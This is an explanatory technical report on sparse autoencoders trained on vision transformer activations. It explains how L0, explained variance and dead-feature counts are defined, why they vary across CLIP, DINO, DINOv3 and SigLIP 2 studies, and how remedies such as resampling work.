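# L0 sparsity and dead features in sparse autoencoders for vision transformers, and what they show about the effects of training

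## Sparse autoencoders, L0 and dead features explained

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger one. It rewrites each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one thing a person can name, such as blue plumage or a crashed car. Each dictionary entry is called a feature, and what it stands for is called a concept. Researchers developed the method mostly on language models and have since applied it to vision transformers, the networks behind image models such as CLIP (trained by OpenAI to match images with captions) and DINOv2 (trained by Meta on images alone).

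Most evaluations of an SAE report two counts: L0, the average number of features active per token, and the number of dead features, which never or almost never become active. Both counts can shift when developers train the underlying transformer with a regulariser, a term or rule that gives the model some property besides low task error. If SAEs of one design give different counts on two transformers that differ only in their training, the difference could come from the SAE's own training, the geometry of the activations or the way each transformer stores concepts, and further evidence is needed to tell which.

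### From an image to the residual stream

A vision transformer cuts an image into a grid of square patches and turns each patch into a vector, its patch token. The ViT-B/32 version of CLIP cuts a 224-by-224-pixel image into patches 32 pixels wide, which gives 49 patch tokens, each a vector of 768 numbers. It also has an extra vector, the CLS token, which gathers information about the whole image from layer to layer. *Sparsity as a Key* (2026), a study of how to spot inputs unlike a model's training data, describes the CLS token as a good summary of the image that entangles many visual attributes in one dense vector.

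Each layer computes an update for every token and adds it to that token's vector. This running sum is called the residual stream. After the sixth layer, a patch token's vector is its original embedding plus the updates from all six layers. Researchers usually train an SAE on the vectors after a single layer.

Studies differ in which tokens they use. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, sampled only patch tokens. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) pools patch and CLS tokens with register tokens, which are extra vectors in some newer models that don't correspond to any patch. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Prisma*, trained separate SAEs for patch and CLS tokens as well as joint ones. The choice affects the average L0, because an average over 49 patch tokens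 and one CLS token is almost entirely an average over patches. One of the joint SAEs in *Prisma*, trained on CLIP after the second layer, had an L0 of about 1,508 over all tokens and 27 on the CLS token alone.

SAEs are useful partly because each of the 768 numbers in a residual stream vector need not stand for anything on its own. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives one reason. Someone could apply an invertible linear map to every vector in the residual stream and undo it in the weights that come next. The model would behave identically but have completely different coordinates, so no single coordinate is special. Neurons inside a layer are more likely to have individual meanings because a nonlinear function acts on each one separately, but many still respond to several unrelated things.

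Elhage and colleagues favour superposition as the explanation: a layer stores more concepts than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions. (They say "feature" where this report says "concept".) In a space of n dimensions, only n directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore hold far more than n concepts, but with some interference, because when one concept is present, those with overlapping directions also look faintly present. This interference matters little if concepts are rare, since two overlapping concepts seldom occur together.

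Elhage and colleagues tested this on small networks that had to represent five artificial concepts, of unequal importance, in two dimensions. When the concepts were usually present, the networks represented only the two most important ones, in perpendicular directions. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, they represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, they represented all five, with the directions arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. The usual argument for SAEs relies on the guess that much of it does.

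### The ReLU SAE and the TopK SAE

An SAE tries to undo the overlap by giving each concept its own unit in a much wider layer. The ones that Joseph and colleagues trained have 49,152 features for 768 dimensions, a factor of 64. The baseline design, which Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied to a one-layer language model, has an encoder and a decoder:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

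x̂ = Dz + b

Here x is the activation vector of one token. The matrix E has one row per feature, and c has one offset per feature. The encoder subtracts the bias vector b from x and computes a pre-activation for each feature. The ReLU then sets negative pre-activations to zero, which gives the feature activations z. A feature fires on a token when its entry in z is above zero. The columns of D are the features' directions, and the decoder adds b back to produce the reconstruction x̂.

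For this ReLU SAE the training loss is

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The right-hand term is the L1 penalty, the sum of the feature activations times a constant λ. Researchers want to keep the number of active features small, but as *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) points out, that number is not differentiable, so gradient descent cannot minimize it directly. They use the L1 penalty as a substitute. The columns of D must also keep a fixed length, usually one. Otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by scaling z down and D up.

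A single feature shows how the penalty produces zeros. Suppose the feature's direction contributes an amount a to the activation vector, and let z be the feature's activation in the SAE. The loss is then (a − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = a − λ/2 if that is positive and at z = 0 otherwise. With λ = 0.4, a contribution of 2 is reduced to 1.8, and a contribution of 0.1 becomes 0. The penalty creates sparsity by setting small contributions to zero, but it also reduces the larger ones, a known defect of ReLU SAEs called shrinkage.

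In a ReLU SAE, L0 results from training and depends on both λ and the activations, and researchers have trouble controlling it. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) aimed for an L0 of about 64 and tried four values of λ spanning a factor of a thousand, but still missed the target on several models. Joseph and colleagues found that the same λ gave an L0 of about 1,111 after CLIP's first layer and 2,068 after its fifth.

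The size of the activations also affects L0. If every activation vector is halved and λ stays the same, then in the one-feature example every contribution that was between λ/2 and λ also becomes zero. L0 falls even though the content of the images hasn't changed. A regulariser could therefore lower L0 just by making a transformer's activations smaller. Stevens and colleagues remove this effect by subtracting the mean activation and rescaling each vector to length one before training the autoencoder.

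The TopK SAE drops the penalty. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, who worked on language models, used

z = TopK(E(x − b))

L = ‖x − x̂‖²

where TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. L0 is now a setting, or more exactly a ceiling, because in practice a ReLU still removes any negative values among the k. With ordinary choices of k almost none are negative and L0 equals k. It can fall well short, though. Joseph and colleagues also trained transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input, and one with k = 512 averaged only 29 active features on the CLS token. As long as L0 sits at the ceiling, a change in the underlying transformer cannot show up in it, and has to appear in the reconstruction error or in how often individual features fire.

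Some designs between these two control the average number of active features per token. Gao and colleagues thought it was probably suboptimal to use the same number for every token, since a patch of blank sky may need fewer features than a patch of crowd. BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a batch, so tokens have k active features on average, but each can have more or fewer. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature and sets activations below it to zero. Simon and colleagues used a version of JumpReLU with a target L0 of 64, but L0 ended above 640 on two biological models.

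### Explained variance and effective rank

A low L0 is worth little if the reconstruction is poor, so researchers report it next to explained variance, the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction captures. The yardstick is a trivial guess, the mean activation μ, for every token:

explained variance = 1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − μ‖²

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and an SAE that does no better than always predicting the mean scores 0. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) reports a score of 0.809 for an SAE on patch and register tokens of a small DINOv2 model.

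Good scores on both measures don't guarantee a useful dictionary. Gao and colleagues note that an SAE with unlimited features and k = 1 could place a feature near every possible activation vector and reconstruct them all without capturing any structure. Reconstruction also becomes trivial as k approaches the number of dimensions.

Effective rank describes the activations themselves, before any SAE comes in. It is, roughly, the number of directions that carry most of their variance. Simon and colleagues compute the eigenvalues of the activations' covariance matrix, which are the variances along its principal directions, divide each by their sum to get shares p₁, p₂ and so on, and take

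effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

If four directions each have a quarter of the variance, the effective rank is 4. If one direction has 97% and the other three have 1% each, it is about 1.2. Other studies apply the same formula to the singular values of the data matrix, which are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues. The effective rank in the second example is then 2.2, so effective ranks from different studies are comparable only if the studies compute them the same way.

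### Counting active, dead and dense features

The table below shows invented activations for an SAE with eight features on five tokens.

| Feature | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 | Fires on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 100% |
| 2 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 40% |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 20% |
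| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 20% |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The five tokens have ten non-zero entries in total, so L0 is 10/5 = 2. Features 4, 6 and 8 never fire, so the dead share is 3/8, or 37.5%. A dense feature is one that fires on a large share of inputs. If the threshold is half of all tokens, only feature 1 is dense, so the dense share is 1/8, or 12.5%.

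The last column also adds up to L0: 100% + 20% + 40% + 20% + 20% = 200%, or 2. In any SAE, L0 is the sum of the features' firing rates, and it doesn't show how that sum is distributed among the features. In another SAE, only features 1 and 2 could fire, each on all five tokens. L0 would still be 2, but six of the eight features would be dead. A third SAE could spread the same ten activations over all eight features and have none dead.

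SAEs with the same L0 can have very different shares of live features. Joseph and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on CLIP's CLS token, one per layer, all with k = 64 and a measured L0 of 64. In the SAE trained after the second layer, 4.86% of the features were alive (about 2,400 of 49,152), compared with 98.90% after the tenth. The average live feature fired on about 2.7% of images after the second layer and 0.13% after the tenth. Explained variance was higher after the second layer (96%) than after the tenth (85%), so an SAE with many dead features can still reconstruct its input well.

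The sum rule limits dense features too. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 2,048 features and k = 512 on GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. The average feature there has to fire on a quarter of all tokens, and they found many features that fired extremely densely.

### Where the line for "dead" lies

There is no standard definition of a dead feature. Simon and colleagues count a feature as dead during training if it has not fired for 256,000 examples, and in their final evaluations if it never fires on 100,000 held-out examples. Gao and colleagues count a feature as dead after 10 million tokens without an activation. Other researchers include features that fire only rarely, with cutoffs as high as 0.1% of tokens.

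A feature that fires on one token in 20,000 (0.005%) fires about 500 times in 10 million tokens, so it is clearly alive. A 0.1% cut-off would still count it as dead. If only features that never fire count as dead, its status depends on the size of the evaluation set. If tokens were independent, the chance that it never fires would be about 0.7% on 100,000 tokens and 61% on 10,000.

In vision transformers, a rare feature is even easier to mistake for a dead one, because patch tokens from the same image are not independent. At about 50 tokens per image, 100,000 tokens come from only 2,000 images. Suppose the feature represents something that appears in one image in 4,000 and covers ten patches of that image. It still fires on one token in 20,000, but the chance that none of the 2,000 images contains it is 61%, compared with 0.7% if tokens were independent. An evaluation set for a vision SAE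 should therefore have enough images, however many tokens it has.

Simon and colleagues checked their cut-off and found that dead rates level off near 100,000 examples for every kind of model they studied. For the vision models, however, they took activations from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Dead rates may well level off later on a more varied set of images, because it has more rare content.

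A percentage cut-off has a different weakness, because the average firing rate is L0 divided by the number of features. With k = 64 and 49,152 features, the average is 0.13%, barely above the 0.1% cut-off. If every feature fired equally often, lowering k to 32 would halve that rate to 0.065% and make the whole dictionary count as dead. The 0.1% cut-off is usable for small dictionaries, but dead-feature counts based on it are hardly comparable between SAEs of different width or k.

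SAEs often have many features near the cut-off between alive and dead. Templeton, Batson and Henighan recalled in an Anthropic research note that most features in the very wide SAEs of *Towards Monosemanticity* fell into an "ultralow density cluster". These features fired very rarely, had no obvious meaning and made up the majority of the dictionary. When so many features are almost dead, the choice of cut-off determines whether the SAE appears mostly alive or mostly dead. Rare firing is not a defect in itself. In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, nearly all features stayed alive while the vast majority rarely fired, as expected of a sparse dictionary.

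### Why a dead feature stays dead

Dead features waste capacity. Simon and colleagues note that if 70% of a 32,000-entry dictionary is dead, the SAE can represent at most 9,600 concepts, and each surviving feature may have to cover several, which brings back the superposition the SAE was meant to remove.

Ordinary training does not correct this by itself. Gradient descent changes each weight according to its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. For feature i, whose encoder weights are the row eᵢ of E, the chain rule gives on each token

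∂L/∂eᵢ = (∂L/∂zᵢ) · gᵢ · (x − b)

where gᵢ is 1 if the feature fires on that token and 0 if it doesn't. A feature that fires on no training token has gᵢ = 0 every time, so its encoder weights get no gradient at all, however badly the SAE reconstructs the activations and however useful the feature could be if it pointed elsewhere. The L1 penalty passes through the same factor and adds nothing. The feature's decoder column is stuck too, since its gradient is proportional to zᵢ, which is zero.

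A feature can be dead for two reasons. Its pre-activation may be negative on every token, so the ReLU always sets it to zero. Or, in a TopK SAE, its pre-activation may be positive on some tokens but never among the k largest. A dead feature can recover only if other parameters change. The activations of live features may shrink enough for it to enter the top k, or the shared bias b may shift enough to turn its negative pre-activation positive. When Simon and colleagues froze b in an experiment with synthetic activations, the features with always-negative pre-activations stayed dead until the end of the run. The number of features that start out this way depends heavily on the activations' outlier severity, which is the length of their mean relative to their spread.

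The same formula may explain the almost-dead features. A feature that fires on one token in a million gets a gradient on only one token in a million, so if training is pushing it towards never firing, it changes more and more slowly as it gets closer. A longer run might have killed some of the features in the ultralow density cluster, in which case the dead count also depends on when training stopped. Remedies such as AuxK supply a gradient where the main loss gives none. AuxK is an auxiliary loss that trains currently dead features to reconstruct what the live ones miss.

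## What values of L0 and dead features are usual in vision transformers

Showing that a regulariser shifted L0 or the number of dead features requires a baseline from ordinary vision transformers, but there is no agreed figure. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* found no consensus on dictionary size or k for these models, so it trained SAEs over a range of settings and kept those that left less than 15% of the variance unexplained. In other work, L0 mostly ranges from 6 to about 2,000 and the share of dead features from zero to 97%. Much of that spread comes from how researchers trained the SAEs.

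### Active features per patch in CLIP

*Prisma* (Joseph and colleagues) reports an L0 of roughly 500 or more active features per patch for CLIP ViT-B/32, with explained variance comparable to that of language SAEs. It cites 12 to 74 per token for GPT-2 small. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), by largely the same team, reports 300 to 700 per patch, compared with 20 to 50 per token for GPT-2. It describes this as 3 to 14 times as many, but the ranges it gives imply at least 6 times.

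The detailed tables in *Prisma* report even higher values. The ReLU SAEs trained on patch tokens alone have an L0 between 758 and 1,008 after eleven of the twelve layers, and they explain 99% of the variance. The residual stream has only 768 dimensions, so after ten of the twelve layers the SAE uses more active features to describe a patch than there are numbers in the patch's vector. These L0 values are small relative to a dictionary of 49,152 features, but the SAE's description is no shorter than the input, so near-perfect reconstruction is no great achievement. The exception is the SAE after the eleventh layer, which has an L0 of 89 and explains 72% of the variance. Its L1 coefficient λ is more than 300 times that of any other.

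L0 depends on λ, the strength of the sparsity penalty, so 500 per patch is only one possible value. In the steering study, Joseph and colleagues trained SAEs with four values of λ on the output of the feed-forward block, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. In the first layer, the strongest penalty gave an L0 of 57 with 89% of the variance explained, and a penalty ten times weaker gave 598 with 99%. In the fourth layer, the same two penalties gave 417 (78%) and 1,978 (98%). All four of these SAEs come from the same CLIP model, but the last has about 35 times as many active features as the first, whose L0 is similar to that of a language SAE.

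The highest L0 in *Prisma* is 122,631 on the CLS token, from an SAE on the image encoder of Kandinsky, an image generator. People have used that SAE to steer image generation, so an SAE with a huge L0 can still be useful, but it is a bad baseline.

### The middle of the image

L0 also depends on a patch's position in the image. In the steering study, Joseph and colleagues found that patches nearer the centre had a higher average L0, in every layer up to the last. They suggest that the central patches hold more information. This is plausible because they trained the SAEs on photographs from ImageNet, and photographers tend to put the subject in the middle. They also found that L0 varied widely between patches, which they attribute to high-norm tokens, patches whose vectors are unusually long.

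A public suite of SAEs shows the same effect. *CLIP-Scope?* introduced eight TopK SAEs for different layers of a CLIP vision transformer. Each has 65,536 features and was trained on 1.2 billion tokens (about 4.7 million images at 257 tokens each) from LAION, a collection of captioned images from the web. TopK fixes L0, so the effect appears in the reconstruction error, which was lower for the outer patches than for those in the middle throughout training. The developers say they haven't shown anything to a high degree of rigour, but the effect has now appeared with two SAE designs and two image collections.

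A comparison of L0 between two transformers should therefore use the same images and crop. Zooming in on the subject could raise L0 without any change to the model.

### CLS tokens against patch tokens

The CLS token behaves differently from the patches, at least in CLIP. In the ReLU SAEs that Joseph and colleagues trained on all tokens together, L0 on the CLS token rises from 27 after the second layer to 1,189 after the twelfth. Over all tokens, it falls from 2,068 after the fifth layer to 1,405 after the twelfth. The steering study places the CLS token's change from sparse to rich around layers 6 and 7. A rise like this is unsurprising, because the CLS token enters the network as the same vector for every image and gains information about the image only through attention.

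However, the size of the contrast depends heavily on λ. In the steering study's SAEs on the fourth feed-forward block, weakening the penalty tenfold multiplied the overall L0 by about 5 and the CLS token's L0 by 86, from 7 to 629. The pattern also doesn't hold in DINO, Meta's predecessor to DINOv2, where Joseph and colleagues measured an L0 of 959 on the CLS token after only the second layer, well above the 549 for all tokens.

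The contrast is sharper for dead features. When Joseph and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs on CLIP's CLS tokens alone, fewer than 5% of features were alive after each of the first four layers. The share alive was 52% after the eighth layer and almost 100% after the last two. Their TopK SAEs on the same tokens show a similar rise from the second layer on, so the trend doesn't depend on one SAE design.

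In these CLS-only ReLU SAEs, L0 fell with depth, whereas in the joint ones it rose. After the third layer it was 712, with only about 1,250 live features, each of which fired on 57% of images on average. After the twelfth it was 386, with nearly the whole dictionary live, and the average feature fired on 0.8% of images. The live share and the firing rates show that a small number of features that fire often give way to many that fire rarely. Judged by L0 alone, the CLS token would seem to get simpler with depth in these SAEs and richer in the joint ones.

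For patch tokens, Joseph and colleagues report the reverse trend, with more dead features in deeper layers, and suggest that information moves from the patches to the CLS token. The CLS trend looks real, but the evidence for the patch trend is much weaker, and the patch trend could easily be a product of the settings. The share of live features is 45% after the second layer, about 98% or more after the third to eighth, and 92%, 85%, 100% and 56% after the next four. The SAEs behind these numbers used values of λ that differ by up to eight orders of magnitude. In the joint SAEs, which train mostly on patches, practically every feature is alive after every layer.

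Lack of data probably explains some of the dead features in early CLS-only SAEs. One pass through ImageNet gives about 1.28 million CLS tokens, or 26 per dictionary entry, while a joint SAE gets about 1,300 tokens per entry. But SAEs trained on late CLS tokens had just as little data and kept nearly all their features alive, so lack of data can't be the only cause. It seems to matter when the vectors also differ little from image to image. In the early layers, over 90% of the dictionary died even though training included ghost gradients, an auxiliary loss meant to keep features from dying.

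### Newer models with almost no dead features

The most detailed recent counts of dead features come from *From Activation to Intervention* by Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), who edit features and reconstruct the image to find out what each feature represents. They trained SAEs on DINOv3, Meta's successor to DINOv2, and SigLIP 2, Google's model for matching images with text. Both are large versions with patches 16 pixels wide. The SAEs use BatchTopK with k = 32, have 16,384 features, and take as input the 256 patch tokens of each image after the second-to-last layer.

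Gu and colleagues trained a separate SAE for each of four image collections: NABirds and CUB (both of birds), Cars, and ImageNet. They counted 0, 1, 2 and 55 dead features respectively on DINOv3, and 105, 78, 85 and 231 on SigLIP 2. The highest count is only 1.4% of the dictionary.

They also count features as almost dead if they fire on less than one token in ten million. This number equals the dead count on the three smaller collections but is larger on ImageNet, at 166 for DINOv3 and 600 for SigLIP 2. The size of the evaluation sets probably explains the difference. ImageNet's standard validation set has 50,000 images, or 12.8 million patches, so a feature that is almost dead but not dead must have fired exactly once, a frequency of about 0.8 in ten million. On the smaller sets, a single firing puts a feature above the threshold, so only dead features can fall below it.

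Gu and colleagues attribute the higher dead-feature counts on ImageNet to its larger number of tokens and to the SAE being less well optimised for it. The training budget supports this explanation, since 100 million tokens cover less than a third of ImageNet's training images once but cover NABirds' about 16 times. However, ImageNet is also far more varied and so has more rare content, which could also raise the counts, and the counts don't distinguish between these two causes.

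The number of dense features varies much less. With a threshold of 1% of tokens, Gu and colleagues find between 363 and 544 dense features in every SAE, or 2% to 3% of the dictionary. For DINOv3 on ImageNet, at least 4 of the 32 features active on an average token must be dense, because there are 407 dense features and each fires on at least 1% of tokens. Elsewhere in the paper, they call a feature dense if it fires on more than 0.1% of images, but such a feature could count as dead under a cut-off of 0.1% of tokens.

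SAEs trained on SigLIP 2 have more dead features than those trained on DINOv3 on all four collections, with the same SAE design, layer and images. Keeping these the same helps isolate the effect of the transformer, but a difference in activation scale alone might explain the result. The reconstruction error on NABirds is 62 for DINOv3 and 0.26 for SigLIP 2, which suggests that the scales differ greatly, and the SAEs for both models used the same learning rate.

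The SAEs in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* also kept nearly all their features alive, but the paper doesn't give the exact share of dead ones. The researchers trained four SAEs on the small DINOv2 model after layer 8. One was trained on register tokens, one on the 2.37% of patches with the longest vectors, and two on all tokens, one for the model with registers and one for the model without. The method section describes a ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty, but the results chart lists TopK with an L0 of 6 for all runs, and the released SAEs are TopK with 2,048 features. With a dictionary this small, the average feature fires on 0.3% of tokens. Before training, the researchers divided each group's activations by a typical vector length, which removes differences in scale between groups. The features from registers and high-norm patches fired slightly more often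 than those from all tokens.

### Why dead shares range from zero to 97%

The CLIP and DINO rows in the table below come from *Prisma*, except the rows for TopK SAEs on all tokens, which come from the steering study. Ranges are across layers for CLIP and DINO, and across the four image collections for DINOv3 and SigLIP 2.

| Model | Layer | Tokens | SAE type | Features | L0 (explained variance) | Dead share | Threshold for "dead" |
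|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 1–12 | CLS and patches | ReLU | 49,152 | 718–2,068 (91–99%) | 0–0.01% | not stated |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 1–12 | patches | ReLU | 49,152 | 89–1,008 (72–99%) | 0–55% | not stated |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 1–12 | CLS | ReLU | 49,152 | 314–935 (65–96%) | 0–97% | not stated |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 1–12 | CLS | TopK | 49,152 | 64 (84–96%) | 1–95% | not stated |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 2–12 | CLS and patches | TopK | 49,152 | 64 (68–83%) | not stated | not stated |
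| DINO ViT-B | 1–12 | CLS and patches | ReLU | 49,152 | 507–1,105 (90–99%) | not stated | not stated |
| DINOv2-small | 8 | registers, high-norm patches or all | TopK | 2,048 | 6 (81% at best) | near zero | not stated |
| DINOv3-L/16 | second to last | patches | BatchTopK | 16,384 | 32 (not stated) | 0–0.3% | not stated |
| SigLIP 2-L/16 | second to last | patches | BatchTopK | 16,384 | 32 (not stated) | 0.5–1.4% | not stated |

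Compared with this baseline, an SAE on DINOv3 with most of its features dead would be far from normal. Several choices in the set-up can produce such a result, so it wouldn't on its own establish anything about DINOv3.

The choice of tokens has the largest visible effect. For one CLIP model and one dictionary size, ReLU SAEs trained on all tokens have practically no dead features, while those trained only on CLS tokens have as many as 97%. Layer has the next largest effect, with features in the CLS-only SAEs mostly dead early in the network and mostly alive late in it. Gu and colleagues used patch tokens from near the end of the network, so SAEs trained on CLS tokens from an early layer should not be expected to match their numbers.

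The share of dead features depends on both dictionary size and training length. Gu and colleagues had about 6,100 training tokens per feature on NABirds and ImageNet. With four times as many features and the same number of training tokens, there would be about 1,500 tokens per feature. If k stayed at 32, the average firing rate would drop from 0.2% to 0.05%, below the 0.1% cut-off. None of the studies in the table gives an explicit threshold for counting a feature as dead, so some of the differences between their dead shares may come from different definitions.

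The type of SAE has a less consistent effect. On CLIP's CLS tokens, ReLU and TopK SAEs both have about 95% dead features after the fourth layer, but after the first layer ReLU SAEs have 96% and TopK SAEs have 53%. The effect of preprocessing is the hardest to judge. Subtracting the mean activation matters most for models with high outlier severity, and neither the DINOv3 nor the DINOv2 study mentions doing it. If most features were dead in an SAE trained on uncentred activations, this therefore couldn't be attributed to the lack of centring alone.

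### Is L0 really higher in vision than in language?

Joseph and colleagues offer several explanations for the high L0 in CLIP, including patch size. CLIP ViT-B/32 divides an image into about 50 tokens, while GPT-2 takes up to 1,024. They divide an L0 of 500 by this ratio of about 20 and get 25 active features per patch, which is within the range for language. In effect, this compares the total number of activations in an image with the total in a full GPT-2 context. But L0 is an average per token, and there is no reason for it to fall tenfold when GPT-2's input is a tenth as long. The paper also reduces a figure of 479 per patch to about 120, a factor of 4 instead of 20, without explaining the change.

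It is still reasonable to think that larger patches raise L0, because a larger patch can contain more things. Joseph and colleagues leave the question open. It could be tested by training the same SAE on transformers that differ only in patch size and comparing L0 at equal explained variance.

Redundancy between patches does not by itself explain a high L0, because repeating features across patches doesn't raise the average number active per patch. If ten patches of sky all activate the same 30 features, L0 is 30. Redundancy does reduce the number of distinct features in an image. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* averages each feature over an image's tokens, partly because many tokens encode similar features, so an image with 50 patches and 500 active features on each has far fewer than 25,000 distinct features. Redundancy could raise L0 only if each patch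 also carried information copied from the rest of the image. Attention makes that possible, but these studies didn't measure it.

Another proposal is that images are denser than text. Natural language has a few very common words and many rare ones, and Joseph and colleagues suggest that visual input may lack this pattern. If more visual concepts are common, more of them will be present at once. The higher L0 in the middle of the image fits this proposal, since it shows that content affects L0, but it only compares patches with other patches, not with words.

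The best-supported explanation is that researchers borrowed their training methods from work on language and haven't yet adapted them. On CLIP's CLS tokens, the TopK SAEs in *Prisma* use 64 active features, and the ReLU SAEs use between 5 and 15 times as many. Yet after every layer, the TopK SAEs explain as much of the variance, to within a percentage point, and often much more. After the twelfth layer, they explain 84%, while the ReLU SAEs explain 65%. At least for CLS tokens, the high L0 was therefore mostly due to the ReLU SAEs rather than to CLIP.

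The comparison is rougher for patches. After the eleventh layer, the ReLU SAE on patches explains 72% of the variance with 89 active features, while the steering study's TopK SAE on all tokens explains 82% with 64. No SAE in these studies explained 99% of the variance on patches with so few active features. Joseph and colleagues found that TopK SAEs with k = 64 and k = 128 still have features that respond to several unrelated things, and they suspect that k needs to be higher. It may take more active features per patch to give each feature a single meaning than to reconstruct the patch's vector well, and the tables measure only reconstruction.

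## The view that dead features are a failure of SAE training

Adam Jermyn and Adly Templeton, in the January issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), write that dead features "cost us compute and don't provide any benefit". People who hold this view assume that a large model has more concepts than any dictionary has captured, so each dead feature could have captured a concept that the SAE missed. They think the feature is dead because optimisation has left it without a gradient, and that the fix is to supply one or reinitialise the feature. Simon and colleagues, who disagree, describe the attitude as "the features are stuck, so push them".

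Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features were dead when they used no remedy, and they cite an Anthropic SAE in which only 12 million of 34 million features were alive.

On this view, if the number of dead features rises after developers regularise a transformer, the SAE needs retuning. For example, a regulariser that shrinks the activations can leave features in a ReLU SAE dead even though the transformer still represents the same things. Halving every activation vector has the same effect as doubling λ, so halving λ would correct for it. Anthropic avoids the problem by multiplying each set of activations by a constant, so that the average vector has length √n in n dimensions and a given λ has the same effect across transformers.

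### How training kills a live feature

Some features start out alive and die during training. In a ReLU SAE, on a token where feature i fires, the loss changes with its activation at the rate

∂L/∂zᵢ = λ − 2dᵢ·(x − x̂)

where dᵢ is the feature's direction and x − x̂ is the residual, the part of the activation vector that the SAE has failed to reconstruct. Training raises the feature's activation only if the residual's component along dᵢ is greater than λ/2. Otherwise it lowers the activation, and if that happens on every token where the feature fires, the feature eventually dies. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, describe switching a feature off as an easy way to reduce the penalty at no cost to reconstruction.

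New features are the most vulnerable because their directions are random. With Anthropic's scaling, an untouched activation vector would have a component of about 1 along a random direction if the variance were spread evenly over all directions. At Anthropic's default λ of 5, a feature needs a component above 2.5 to avoid being pushed down by the penalty. If the full penalty applied from the first step, it would push nearly every feature down on nearly every token before the feature had time to turn towards something useful. That may be why the training recipe in the April issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) starts λ at zero and raises it over the first 5% of training, or 10,000 steps in a typical run of 200,000.

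A high learning rate kills features in a different way. Suppose a feature's largest pre-activation on any token is 0.3. If an update lowers its offset by 0.1, the feature still fires on some tokens, and the gradient on those tokens can reverse a mistaken update. Lowering the offset by 0.5 makes the pre-activation negative on every token, so no gradient is left to reverse the change. An update that raises the offset too far leaves the feature firing, so the gradient can always correct it. Large, noisy steps therefore kill features over time without reviving any.

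There is little direct evidence on how learning rates affect dead features. Gao and colleagues say only that, anecdotally, lower rates gave fewer dead features, and that the number of dead features fell when they decayed the rate of an SAE they had already been training. They also found that the largest rate at which training converges is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of features. The largest usable rate for one dictionary is therefore twice the limit for a dictionary four times as wide.

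The evidence is much better for k, which controls sparsity in a TopK SAE as λ does in a ReLU SAE. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 65,536 features on the residual stream of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 15, 61% of the features were dead with an L0 of 32, 19% with 64 and 0.4% with 128. The activations came from the same layer of the same model, so the SAE's settings alone caused the difference. Few researchers, however, would want to quadruple L0 just to reduce the number of dead features.

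### Resampling dead features

Bricken and colleagues introduced the oldest of these remedies, resampling, in *Towards Monosemanticity*. It interrupts training at intervals and does the following:

1. List the features that have not fired for a set number of tokens.
2. Find directions in activation space where the reconstruction error is high.
3. Overwrite the weights of the dead features so that they point in those directions, then resume training.

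A reset feature responds to tokens that the SAE reconstructs badly, so it fires on some of them and gets a gradient again. Gao and colleagues used resampling when they trained ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 small to compare with their TopK SAEs. They resampled four times per run, trying intervals of 12,500 and 25,000 steps. The ReLU SAEs ended up with few dead features, about as many as the TopK SAEs or fewer.

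Resampling works less well in larger SAEs. Jermyn and Templeton report that the share of dead features grows with SAE size, and that very large SAEs can easily have more than half their features dead even with resampling.

Nerrise, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *GeoSAE*, object to resampling for other reasons. They trained SAEs on the CLS tokens of BrainIAC, a vision transformer for brain MRI scans, and propose their own remedy, a loss term that encourages similar pre-activations for scans that the transformer represents similarly. The term acts before TopK discards anything, so every feature gets a gradient. They write that combining resampling with this term made training unstable, because the reset features started far from the pattern that the term favours. They also write that resampling alone produced features that converged on the dominant signal in the scans and did not cover the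 different clinical categories.

Their complaint about instability applies only to a combination that few others would use. The complaint about convergence could apply more widely, because if the same thing is missing from all the poor reconstructions, resampling will point many features at it at once.

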